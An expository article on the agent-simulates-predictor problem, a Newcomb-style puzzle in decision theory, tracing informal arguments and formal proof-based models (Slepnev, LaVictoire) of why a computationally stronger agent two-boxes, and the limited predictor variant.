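# Agent simulates predictor: can a predictor recognise the policy of an agent that can predict it?

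## What is the agent-simulates-predictor problem?

The agent-simulates-predictor problem, or ASP, is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses an agent's choice and sets the rewards based on that guess before the agent chooses. In ASP the agent has enough computing power to work out the guess, and if it follows any of several well-known theories of rational choice, it ends up with less money because of this extra power. The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed the problem in April 2010 on a private mailing list. Vladimir Slepnev, another member of the list, published it with Drescher's permission in May 2011 on the forum LessWrong.

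### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb devised the original problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969 (Wikipedia, *Newcomb's problem*). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99% of similar cases put the million in the opaque box if and only if the predictor expected her to one-box. The predictor has since left, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

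| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the lower figure is $1,000 larger than the upper one. One option dominates another if it does better whatever the state of the world, and under the principle of dominance the agent should choose the dominant option, which here is taking both boxes. Under another standard principle she should maximise expected utility, which means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and picking the option with the highest total. Nozick's example brought the two principles into conflict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

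The conflict is about which probabilities go into the sum. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, before discussing Newcomb's problem, that a table like the one above is a safe guide only if the states along the top are independent of the acts down the side. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the agent's choice, since nothing she does can move money into a closed box, but her choice is also very good evidence about what the box contains.

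Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by its effects. Suppose the agent thinks the opaque box is full with probability p. Her choice has no effect on p, so one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p dollars to her and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing, whatever p is. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by how good the news would be if she learned that she had chosen it. Given that she one-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, it is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth $10,000 plus the sure $1,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

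The predictor need not be anywhere near this good for one-boxers to come out ahead. Write p₁ for the chance that a one-boxer finds the opaque box full, and p₂ for the chance that a two-boxer does. One-boxers earn 1,000,000p₁ on average and two-boxers earn 1,000,000p₂ + 1,000. One-boxers therefore do better exactly when

1,000,000p₁ > 1,000,000p₂ + 1,000, that is, when p₁ − p₂ > 0.001.

With the 99% predictor, the difference is 0.98, far above the threshold. If the predictor has the same accuracy q for both kinds of people, then p₁ = q and p₂ = 1 − q, and the condition becomes q > 0.5005, which a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss can meet.

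Causal decision theorists can accept this arithmetic but reply that it compares two groups of people, and the agent in front of the boxes is not choosing which group's past to have. Whether the problem is then unfair to rational agents is an old dispute. Causal decision theorists can also point to cases where following the evidence looks foolish. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss alongside Newcomb's problem, a lesion of the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking does no harm. EDT tells the agent to give up this harmless pleasure because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

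Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the two cases by asking what a CDT agent would do if she could bind herself in advance, before the predictor makes her prediction in one case and before the cancer spreads in the other. She would gladly bind herself to one-box, since this would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing and fill the box. But she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, since that would do nothing for her health. Unlike the lesion, the predictor responds to a model of how the agent will choose. So it matters a good deal what kind of model the predictor has and what the agent can find out about it.

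### The agent as a program

When the agent is human, descriptions of the problem usually don't specify how the predictor makes her prediction. Her method is much easier to specify if the agent is a computer program, because what a program returns on a given input is a fixed fact about that program. A predictor who has the source code can find the output by running the program, or by reasoning about it without running it, as a programmer may see at a glance that a loop will never end.

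This picture also puts the agent inside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to explain how this differs from being outside it. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, affects it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head, so for him it is a function that turns button presses into pictures. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is made of the same materials as the rest of it, and her action is one more fact about it. The environment may contain copies of her, or other things that have good models of her.

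Agents in Emmy's position can face Newcomb's problem. The agent's choice and the world's response are not cleanly separated, because the predictor, which is part of the world, has already worked out the choice. The predictor is also a process in the agent's environment, so an agent with enough computing power could work out what the predictor does.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is an attempt to say how a program in this position should choose. In its first version, which Wei Dai (2009) set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output. The world is another program, P, which calls S, perhaps several times. The agent considers how P would run if S returned each possible output on input X, and returns the output whose result it most prefers. It never uses X to rule out the possible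 worlds that X seems to exclude. Dai's first example is a bet called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it expects only to lose $100 by paying. A UDT agent still gives heads and tails their original weights, and it pays because the policy of paying is worth $4,950 more on average than the policy of refusing. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) also treats giving up conditioning on observations as the essence of the theory.

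Such an agent has no trouble with ordinary Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by running S, the world program P calls S twice, first inside the predictor and later in front of the boxes, and both calls return the same output. P ends with the agent holding $1,000,000 if S returns "one-box" and $1,000 if S returns "two-box", so the agent one-boxes without needing a contract to bind it beforehand. It also one-boxes if the predictor runs a different program that is logically equivalent to S, because Dai's agent takes into account whatever follows logically from its output, not only what the output physically causes.

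### Drescher's version

Drescher kept the boxes and the payoffs but changed what the two parties know about each other. His predictor knows which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power it has, and she reasons from this high-level understanding instead of running a detailed simulation. Similarly, a spectator who could not work out any of a chess champion's moves can still predict with great confidence that the champion will beat a beginner. The agent runs UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full detail.

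Suppose the agent simulates the predictor and finds that it expects one-boxing and has filled the opaque box. The agent has deduced this, so it gives it probability 1, and supposing that it takes one action or the other cannot change a probability of 1. One-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so two-boxing is better. If the simulation instead shows that the box is empty, one-boxing would bring nothing and two-boxing $1,000, so two-boxing is again better. In the notation used above, the agent's own p₁ and p₂ are now equal, both 1 or both 0, so their difference is zero, less than the 0.001 that would make one-boxing worthwhile. The agent therefore concludes that it should two-box, as CDT does, even though it was designed to one-box.

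The predictor can follow this reasoning without knowing in advance what her own prediction will be. She only needs to know that the agent will find out the prediction, treat it as settled, and prefer two boxes either way. She therefore concludes that the agent will two-box, and leaves the opaque box empty. Dai explained the predictor's reasoning in similar terms in a comment thirteen years after the first public discussion of the problem.

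When the agent then chooses, its simulation correctly shows that the predictor expects two-boxing and has left the opaque box empty. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The story is consistent, even though the predictor bases its prediction on the agent while the agent regards that prediction as independent of its choice. The predictor knows that the agent reasons this way and uses that fact to work out what the agent will choose. The predictor's forecast is true, and the agent's simulation of the predictor is accurate.

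A one-line program that returns "one-box" on every input does better, even though it cannot simulate anything. It is so simple that the predictor can read it, see that it will one-box, and fill the opaque box. The program then gets $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than the far more powerful agent gets. It is not a wise program, because it would also one-box if the predictor were tossing a coin, or if both boxes were transparent and the one meant for the $1,000,000 were empty.

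### Why the result was unwelcome

One reason is that UDT was supposed to have dealt with Newcomb's problem already. Its agents do not update on what they see, so one might expect them to be unaffected by seeing a full or an empty box. ASP first came up in public in November 2010, when Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2010), put it second on a list of open problems in decision theory in *Another attempt to explain UDT*. A commenter using the name ata made this point by asking why the agent would not one-box anyway, for the same reason that it pays in counterfactual mugging.

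Slepnev answered that the existing formal versions of UDT would never find a proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to expect one-boxing. More generally, the agent works out the prediction itself rather than receiving it as part of X, the input that UDT does not update on. Dai's 2009 design leaves all questions about what follows from what to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for a theory nobody yet had. If that subroutine can compute the predictor's output, it returns the same definite result whichever choice the agent considers. The agent therefore updates on mathematical facts even though it does not update on its observations. Demski and Garrabrant list extending updatelessness to mathematical facts, which they call "logical updatelessness", among the major open problems of the field.

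It also seems wrong that thinking more should leave an agent worse off. An agent that can get information for free can normally do at least as well as before, because it can ignore the information. Yudkowsky and Soares list never assigning negative value to information as one of the merits of functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. In ASP, merely being able to get a piece of information costs the agent nearly a million dollars. It loses the money when the predictor assesses its abilities, before the agent has computed anything.

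ata also suggested that the agent could decide not to simulate the predictor, and that the predictor could foresee this. Slepnev agreed that a human being can win this way, but wrote that the formal versions of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking". Adding an exception by hand for this one case would not help much, since he wanted a general theory that leads to the right behaviour in ASP just as UDT leads to one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem. The agent could even simulate the predictor without harm if it ignored the result, so the problem lies in a decision rule that acts on whatever the agent has managed to compute.

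In the discussion under cousin_it's post, Vladimir Nesov, another regular contributor, argued that there was nothing to repair because the predictor might as well be a rock. Her output does not depend on the agent's decision, the story stipulates that she is a "two-boxing" rock, and an agent can hardly be blamed for failing to influence a rock. Drescher replied that the prediction fails to depend on the decision only in the sense of "depend" that UDT uses, and that whether this is the right sense for making decisions was the question at issue. Dai later made the same point from the predictor's side, arguing that this predictor, unlike a rock, reasons from premises about the agent's decision theory and computing power. On the narrow issue of what the problem says, I think Drescher and Dai can be answered only by changing the problem, because the predictor may well fill the box if she is given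 a different agent to think about.

 

Nesov later preferred a version in which the agent is free to decide whether to simulate the predictor and how to use the result, if at all.

The same problem arises in games without boxes or predictors. Drescher derived ASP from cases of the prisoner's dilemma that Dai and others were already discussing, and the next item on Slepnev's list is a bargaining game. Two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums total more than $10, both get nothing, and otherwise each gets what he wrote. Two superintelligent players could presumably settle on $5 each. But a human facing a superintelligence can write down $9, knowing that his opponent will foresee this, take it as given, and ask for the remaining $1 because it can do no better. As in ASP, the weaker party only has to know that the stronger one will work out his move and respond in the way that is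 best for itself, and he doesn't need detailed knowledge of its thoughts.

Drescher ends his statement of the problem by saying that the agent would gain from following a different theory, one that leads it to leave the $1,000 behind in this situation, provided that the predictor is also *able to work out* that it will. The second condition is as important as the first. Suppose the agent resolves to one-box whatever its simulation shows, but the predictor cannot distinguish it from an agent that would take the extra $1,000. She leaves the opaque box empty, the agent one-boxes anyway, and it gets nothing, $1,000 less than if it had never made the resolution.

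The one-line program meets the second condition easily, because anyone can read all of it. A powerful agent has more difficulty, because it could compute the prediction and act on it. The predictor has to be convinced that it won't, even though she has less computing power than the agent and can't follow its thinking in detail. The wider question is whether someone can recognise the policy of an agent more powerful than herself, and what the agent would have to be like to make that possible.

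## How can a weaker predictor foresee a stronger agent, and why does the agent lose?

Proving what a program will return can take much less work than running it. Suppose a program counts from zero up to a number with a hundred digits and then returns 1. No computer could finish the count, but anyone who reads the code can prove in a few lines that the program returns 1. The proof has to include the hundred-digit number, but not every step of the count. More generally, a proof about a run of T steps can sometimes be about as short as T written out in digits, a length that grows like log T. So a predictor that could never run the agent to the end may still be able to prove what the agent will do.

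However, the agent in ASP does something more complicated than counting. It reasons, and its action depends on what it proves. To foresee the action without repeating the reasoning, the predictor needs a general fact about that reasoning, such as that it never reaches a false conclusion. Extra running time may not be enough to establish such a fact, because the fact may not follow from the predictor's axioms.

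Most of the models use two formal systems. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a set of axioms about the whole numbers. It can also describe how programs run, since numbers can encode the states of a computer. ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory and is much stronger. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so a search through PA's proofs will never find a proof that PA is consistent, however long it runs. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, and the proof is not especially long. More computation lets a program read longer proofs, while stronger axioms let it prove statements that have no proof of any length in the weaker system. One party can have more computation while the other has stronger axioms.

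### Agents that act on proofs

Slepnev described the kind of agent these models use in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). As in Dai's theory, the world is a program that calls the agent, and here it returns a payoff U. The agent has its own source code and the world's, so it is uncertain only about what it hasn't yet worked out. It searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if A = a, then U = u", where A is its own action. Then it takes the action a from the theorem with the largest u.

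Write A = 1 for one-boxing and A = 2 for two-boxing. For the ordinary Newcomb problem, two theorems follow easily:

A = 1 → U = 1,000,000

A = 2 → U = 1,000

The agent can derive both from the world program without examining its own code. It compares the payoffs and one-boxes.

The agent is a deterministic program and will take only one of the two actions, so one of the theorems has a false premise. A statement "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false, so if the agent one-boxes, "A = 2 → U = 5,000,000" is true. What would the agent do if it found a proof of that statement?

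If the proof system is sound, the agent one-boxes, and no theorem in its collection has a payoff above $1,000,000. Let "A = a → U = u" be the theorem with the largest payoff in the collection. The agent does a, and since the theorem is true, it receives u. The collection includes the theorem that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so u is at least that much. Only one-boxers receive that much in this world, so the agent must one-box, and u is exactly $1,000,000.

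One reader of Slepnev's post wondered why the agent can't follow this argument itself, conclude that it will one-box, and then use A ≠ 2 to derive any payoff at all for two-boxing. The reader worked out that the argument assumes the agent's own system is consistent, which the system cannot prove. The agent also can't learn its action by tracing its own run, because the run checks every proof up to the maximum length, and a proof that records all of this is longer than the maximum.

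### Spurious proofs

Soundness guarantees that the agent gets the payoff stated in the theorem it acts on. It guarantees much less about the actions the agent rejects. A spurious proof is a valid proof about an action the agent doesn't take, whose conclusion is true only because the agent doesn't take it. Such a proof can make a good action look bad, and the conclusion is then true because the agent rejects the action.

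*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits the logician Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, constructs a case. The payoff is 5 if A = 1 and 10 otherwise. Another program hands the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action leads to a payoff u, while every other action leads to at most u, the agent takes that action. Let X be the statement

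(A = 1 → U = 5) and (A ≠ 1 → U ≤ 5).

The program that supplies the proofs looks for a proof of X and gives it to the agent if it finds one. Suppose that a proof of X exists. Then the agent receives it, does 1 and gets 5. The first half of X is now true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So if X is provable, X is true, and the system can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if X is provable, then X" also proves X. A proof of X therefore exists, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

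This can also happen without a malicious supplier. Suppose the world program performs a long computation before it returns the 10. The natural proof that the other action yields 10 has to cover this computation, but the spurious proof doesn't and may be much shorter. An agent designed to try the actions with the shortest proofs first could then find the spurious proof by accident.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the danger. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a module that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, in a world where A = 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and A = 2 yields 5. The module assigns 99% probability to both "A = 1 → U = 1" and "A = 2 → U = 5". The agent chooses 2, which makes both statements true. A test that rewards the module for assigning high probability to true statements would therefore give it a high score.

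Slepnev's original agent avoids the trap in these small worlds because it finishes its search before it acts. In the world that pays 5 or 10, it would find the easy theorem that A = 2 leads to 10, so by the argument from soundness it would receive at least 10. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) proves a similar result for an agent with no limit on the length of proofs, which needs an extra rule that makes it do whatever its system proves it will not do. But an exhaustive search protects the agent only if there is a theorem about the better action to find, and in ASP there isn't one.

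### Slepnev's model of 2011

Slepnev added a formal model when he published Drescher's problem. The agent searches all proofs up to length M and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The predictor searches all proofs up to a much smaller length N, and if it proves what the agent will do, it fills or empties the opaque box accordingly. The predictor's proof system also has one axiom that the agent's lacks, namely that the agent's system is consistent.

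The predictor can then reason about the agent's choice. Let X be the amount in the opaque box, which the predictor doesn't yet know. The agent has time to trace the predictor's whole computation, so it will find a proof that the box contains X, and therefore proofs that one-boxing yields X and two-boxing yields X + 1,000. Suppose the agent one-boxes. Since it takes the action with the greatest proven payoff, it must also have found a proof that one-boxing yields at least X + 1,000. Its system would then prove two different payoffs for one-boxing, and hence that the agent doesn't one-box. But the system can also verify, by tracing the agent's run, that the agent does one-box. The system would therefore be inconsistent, which the predictor's extra axiom rules out. The predictor concludes that the agent two-boxes, so it leaves the box empty.

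This proof is short because it doesn't work through the agent's search. It covers everything the agent might think by assuming that the agent's system is consistent. It mentions M, which takes only about log M symbols to write, and doesn't use the value of X. N therefore only has to be large enough for these few lines.

Some readers thought the extra axiom gave the predictor an unfair advantage. One of them pointed out that the agent could not have a matching axiom about the predictor, because both systems would then be inconsistent. Suppose that S and T each prove the other consistent. If T were inconsistent, S could prove that it was, which would contradict S's theorem that T is consistent, so S would be inconsistent too. T can prove this implication. Since T also proves that S is consistent, it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do that.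 Exchanging S and T in the argument shows that S is inconsistent as well. The reader also said that a consistent predictor without the extra axiom would not find a proof of the agent's action.

Another reader objected that the model didn't specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way, which the reader thought would happen when the agent simulates it. With the axiom, the predictor does find a proof if N is large enough, so the reader was wrong about that case. But the omission matters if N is too small or the axiom is missing. If the predictor then fills the opaque box by default, the agent traces the predictor's computation, finds that the box is full, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. In a later discussion, Slepnev accepted that the model was underspecified here and guessed that the predictor should leave the opaque box empty. His correspondent proposed a predictor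 that fills the box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing. Slepnev thought the agent would still two-box, for the same reason as before.

Someone also suggested that the agent might prove that relying on any proof longer than N would leave it with only $1,000. The reply was that the agent could prove something like this, but its rule gives it no way to act on the conclusion, as with the earlier idea that it might stop thinking.

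### LaVictoire's lemma

In 2015 the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire published a pair of models that separate axioms from computation more cleanly. In both, one party reasons in ZFC but can read only proofs up to length N, while the other reasons in PA and can read every PA proof, which no real machine could do. The models differ only in which party is the agent and which is the predictor.

| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
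|---|---|---|
| Agent | ZFC, proofs up to length N | PA, all proofs |
| Predictor | PA, all proofs | ZFC, proofs up to length N |
| Agent's choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

LaVictoire's predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that the agent two-boxes, and stops at the first one it finds. It fills the box if it has proved that the agent one-boxes, and leaves the box empty if it has proved that the agent two-boxes or has found neither proof.

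His agent differs a little from Slepnev's. It makes several passes through the proofs available to it, looking first for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It acts on the first proof it finds and two-boxes if it finds none. Because it starts with the highest payoff, it can stop at the first proof without missing a better one.

Both results depend on a lemma about any program A that returns either 1 or 2. Suppose that ZFC has a proof, of length about log T, that A finishes within T steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of length about log T of the statement

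A = 1 ↔ PA proves that A = 1.

The double arrow means that each side implies the other. The same holds with 2 in place of 1.

The right-to-left direction of the lemma, that if PA proves A = 1 then A = 1, follows from the soundness of PA. ZFC can prove that PA is sound by constructing the whole numbers as a set, then proving that PA's axioms are true of them and that its rules of inference preserve truth.

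For the left-to-right direction, suppose that A returns 1. It does so within T steps, so a PA proof can list the state of the computation after each step, show that each state follows from the one before, and conclude that the result is 1. The PA proof may be enormous, but the ZFC proof can avoid writing it out by proving that PA can verify any finished run in this way and applying that fact to A.

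LaVictoire estimated the length of the PA proof as a constant times the number of steps. A commenter replied that length should be counted in symbols, because that determines how long it takes to find or check a proof, and that the number of symbols grows faster. After k steps a machine may have written on k squares of its tape, so describing the tape takes about k symbols. Over T steps this adds up to on the order of T² symbols. The commenter was also unsure whether a constant number of lines would suffice to prove each step, but would have been surprised if the total were not polynomial in T. The correction does not affect the two results, because the party that uses PA has no limit on the length of its proofs.

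### When the agent trusts the predictor

Here the agent has stronger axioms than the predictor, but the predictor searches for longer. LaVictoire shows that if N is large enough, the agent one-boxes and the predictor fills the box.

1. The agent goes through a finite list of proofs at most four times, so it always finishes. Its running time is exponential in N, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. But an expression such as 2^(cN) takes only about log N symbols to write, so the ZFC proof that the agent finishes is short.

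2. By the lemma, ZFC proves that A = 1 ↔ PA proves that A = 1, and likewise for A = 2.

3. The predictor fills the box exactly when it finds a PA proof that A = 1. Since ZFC proves that PA is sound, it also proves that the predictor will not come across a proof of the wrong action. ZFC therefore proves that the box is full if and only if A = 1.

4. It follows that ZFC proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000. For large N, both proofs are shorter than N.

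5. On its first pass the agent looks for $1,001,000. Suppose that it finds a proof that two-boxing leads to this sum. It two-boxes immediately, and ZFC can verify this by tracing the run, so ZFC proves A = 2. But together with line 4, the proof gives two-boxing two different payoffs, so ZFC also proves A ≠ 2. If ZFC is consistent, this cannot happen. The same argument rules out a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000, and the first pass finds nothing.

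6. On its second pass the agent looks for $1,000,000. If it came first to a proof that two-boxing leads to this sum, it would act on that proof and create the same contradiction. So the first proof it reaches is about one-boxing, and line 4 guarantees that there is one. The agent one-boxes.

7. The agent has now finished its run with A = 1. PA can trace the run, and the predictor finds the resulting proof and fills the box. The agent gets $1,000,000.

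Spurious proofs exist, which is consistent with lines 5 and 6. Once a long proof has traced the agent's run to its end and established A = 1, another line or two gives "A = 2 → U = 1,001,000". These proofs are harmless because they are longer than N.

This agent never works out whether the box is full. It doesn't have time to repeat the predictor's search, and any other method would require it to prove its own action first. But its stronger axioms let it prove, without repeating the search, that the predictor will be right whichever action the agent takes, which makes one-boxing pay.

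### When the agent simulates the predictor

With the roles reversed, the agent searches all the proofs in PA, and the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N. We write P = 1 if the predictor fills the box and P = 2 if the predictor leaves it empty.

1. The predictor's search is finite, so the lemma applies to the predictor. ZFC proves that P = 1 ↔ PA proves that P = 1, and likewise for P = 2. Whatever the predictor does, then, the agent will be able to prove it.

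2. Suppose that P = 1. PA proves that the box is full, and so it proves A = 2 → U = 1,001,000. On its first pass the agent will find a proof of a payoff of $1,001,000. The first one it finds cannot be about one-boxing, because the agent would then one-box and receive only $1,000,000, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So the agent two-boxes.

3. Suppose that P = 2. PA proves that the box is empty, and so it proves A = 2 → U = 1,000 and A = 1 → U = 0. The passes for $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 find nothing, since the agent would act on any such proof and fail to get the money, which again would make PA unsound. On the pass for $1,000 the agent finds the proof about two-boxing. It cannot first find one that gives $1,000 for one-boxing, for the same reason. So the agent two-boxes here as well.

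4. The agent two-boxes whichever prediction the predictor makes. The argument so far has used only the two programs, the lemma and the soundness of PA, all of which are available in ZFC. For large N, ZFC therefore has a proof of A = 2 that is shorter than N.

5. The predictor finds this proof. It doesn't find a proof of A = 1 first, because ZFC is consistent and can't prove both. It leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

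Lines 2 and 3 reproduce the informal reasoning that led Drescher's predictor to expect two-boxing, with every assumption now explicit. Slepnev commented that this model was very similar to his own 2011 model, and LaVictoire agreed. LaVictoire mainly adds the comparison with the other case. The agent in each model follows the same rule and must find proofs about the same payoffs, so the rule by itself doesn't cause the loss. The agent also doesn't need a weak predictor to succeed, or a strong one to fail, in any single sense of "strong". An agent that can compute the prediction treats it as a settled fact, like the result of a long multiplication, while an agent that can't compute it but can prove the predictor's reasoning sound can still connect its choice to the contents of the box.

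### A version without step counts

The calculations about proof length are the least tidy part of these models. In a follow-up post, LaVictoire wrote out a version that avoids them. The idea came from Jessica Taylor, another researcher on these problems, and was already on a list of topics that Fallenstein wanted written up.

In this version, the agent and the predictor both have oracles, imaginary devices that answer certain questions instantly. A halting oracle can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. It can therefore tell whether ZFC proves a given statement, since one can write a program that searches through ZFC's proofs and stops if it finds a proof of that statement. A second-level oracle can tell whether a program that uses a halting oracle will ever stop.

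The weaker set of axioms also changes, to PA + Π₁, which consists of the axioms of PA and every true Π₁ statement. A Π₁ statement is a claim that every whole number has some property that a finite computation can check for each number. "This program never halts" is an example, because it means that, for every n, the program has not halted after n steps. One can think of PA + Π₁ as PA with a halting oracle. No ordinary program could list its axioms, but a second-level oracle can answer questions about what it proves.

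The new lemma concerns any statement φ built out of Π₁ statements with "and", "or" and "not". For every such φ, ZFC proves

φ ↔ PA + Π₁ proves φ.

The right-to-left direction again follows from soundness, because ZFC proves that all the axioms of PA + Π₁ are true of the whole numbers. For the other direction, we can rewrite φ as a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of Π₁ statements and negations of Π₁ statements. If φ is true, at least one alternative is true. The Π₁ statements in that alternative are true, so they are axioms of PA + Π₁. Each negation in it means that some number lacks a checkable property, and PA can prove this by calculation for a particular such number. PA + Π₁ therefore proves the whole alternative, and so proves φ.

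The lemma applies to a party with a halting oracle for ZFC because such a party acts on the answers to a few questions like "does ZFC prove this statement?" The answer "no" is a Π₁ statement, since it means that no number encodes a proof of the statement. What the party does can therefore be described by a combination of Π₁ statements and their negations.

The two results are the same as before. If the agent has the oracle for ZFC and the predictor has the second-level oracle for PA + Π₁, the agent proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and one-boxes. If the oracles are exchanged, ZFC proves that the agent two-boxes whether the box is full or empty, and the predictor leaves it empty. The dispute over whether a proof takes T or T² symbols and the condition that N be large enough no longer matter.

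The drawback is that nobody could build either party. LaVictoire places the models on a scale from realistic examples to manageable proofs. In the version at the realistic end, both parties have finite searches, one with a much higher limit than the other. His first pair of models lies in between, with a finite search on one side and an oracle on the other. He also notes that PA plus axioms stating that PA is sound could replace ZFC, although one would then have to show that this system also proves PA + Π₁ sound.

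### What the losing agent can prove

One could argue that the agent that reasons in PA is right to two-box, because it has no grounds for trusting the predictor. A comment on LaVictoire's first post pointed out that in both his model and Slepnev's, the agent's system does not prove that the predictor's system is consistent. PA cannot rule out a contradiction in ZFC. If there were one, the predictor could find a proof of one-boxing or of two-boxing regardless of what the agent does, and its prediction would be worthless.

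Giving the agent the axiom that ZFC is consistent doesn't repair the model. The predictor's argument depends on a ZFC proof that the agent's system is sound. With the new axiom, that proof would also have to show that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove unless it is inconsistent. The agent would have a reason to trust the predictor, but the predictor could no longer use this argument to predict the agent.

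The same comment still called the result worrying, because the agent's system proves A = 1 → U = 0 and doesn't prove A = 1 → U = 1,000,000. It would be less strange if the system proved both, which would show that such statements were no guide to action, or neither, which would leave the agent with no verdict on one-boxing. Instead, the agent has a valid proof, spurious in the sense defined above, that one-boxing would get it nothing. The proof starts from the fact that the box is empty, and the box is empty only because the predictor has proved that the agent will take both.

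Searching from the highest payoff downwards doesn't help the agent here, because there is no proof that one-boxing pays more. Suppose PA proved A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 as well as A = 1 → U = 0. It would then prove A ≠ 1, and from that it could derive that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000. The agent would find a proof of that payoff on its first pass and one-box, but the box would be empty, so PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, it can't prove the theorem that would have led the agent to one-box. Soundness only prevents the agent from overestimating the payoff of the action it takes, so the agent can still underestimate the payoff of the action it rejects.

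## What changes when the predictor runs the agent for a limited time?

The most direct way to predict a program is to run it. A predictor with little computing power can do this as well, provided that it settles in advance when to give up. Slepnev described a predictor of this kind in March 2012, in what he called the limited predictor problem (LPP), and he gave Dai much of the credit for the ideas. The predictor runs the agent's code for N steps. If the agent has returned "one-box" by then, the predictor fills the opaque box. If the agent has returned "two-box", or is still running, the predictor assumes two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent then runs again in front of the boxes, this time without a limit. (Since the predictor contains a working copy of the agent, the agent may wonder which of the two it is, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson does in *Dude, it’s like you read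 my mind*.)

| | Agent finishes within N steps | Agent needs more than N steps |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst thing the agent can do is think for a long time and then one-box.

The one-line program that always returns "one-box" wins here too, but Slepnev didn't count it as a solution. He wanted a single agent that reads the world program, works out which action pays most, and handles every problem sufficiently similar to this one. For example, it should still win if someone swaps the labels of the two actions, or if the copy of its code inside the predictor has extra spaces and comments. Such an agent needs some time to read the problem and will always fail if N is very small, so Slepnev was willing to assume that N is larger than some minimum. He first expected to find a program that would succeed for every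 N above that minimum.

### An agent with a halting oracle

An agent with a halting oracle can do this. Slepnev used the agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which uses its oracle only to check what some formal system S, such as PA, can prove. The agent proceeds as follows.

1. For each action a, it asks whether S proves A ≠ a. If S does, the agent immediately does a.
2. For each action a, it finds a payoff u such that S proves A = a → U = u.
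3. It takes the action with the largest u.

The predictor in this version can run the agent's code step by step, including the calls to the oracle.

The oracle answers immediately, however long the proof is. The boxes allow only four payoffs, so if the agent tries each payoff for each action, it asks at most ten questions, two in the first step and eight in the second. It also has to write out each question, which contains the world program and therefore N. But N has only about log N digits, so the agent's running time grows far more slowly than N and is below the limit when N is large enough.

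This bound holds whatever the oracle answers, so S can prove it without knowing the answers. S can therefore prove that the predictor's run of the agent will finish and return the same action as the run in front of the boxes. From this, S derives the same two theorems as in the ordinary Newcomb problem, that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000.

The first step of the agent's procedure keeps it from finding incorrect payoffs. Suppose S also proved A = 1 → U = 0. One-boxing would then have two different payoffs, so S would prove A ≠ 1. The agent would discover this in its first step and one-box, so S would have proved a falsehood. This can't happen if S is sound, so the agent finds only the two correct payoffs and one-boxes well before the predictor runs out of time.

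### When N is random

An ordinary program has no oracle, so it must look for proofs itself. The agents with finite searches in the previous section go through all proofs up to some length. Slepnev found that such an agent can't solve most limited predictor problems, even when N is very large.

The obstacle comes from the length of N. A number is algorithmically random if no program much shorter than its binary digits can produce it. If N is such a number, the predictor's source code needs about log₂ N bits to define it. A proof about the world program has to quote that program, which contains the predictor, so the proof is longer than log₂ N bits. There are about N strings of that length, so an agent that checks strings in order of length takes more than N steps to reach the proof it needs, and by then the predictor has stopped running it.

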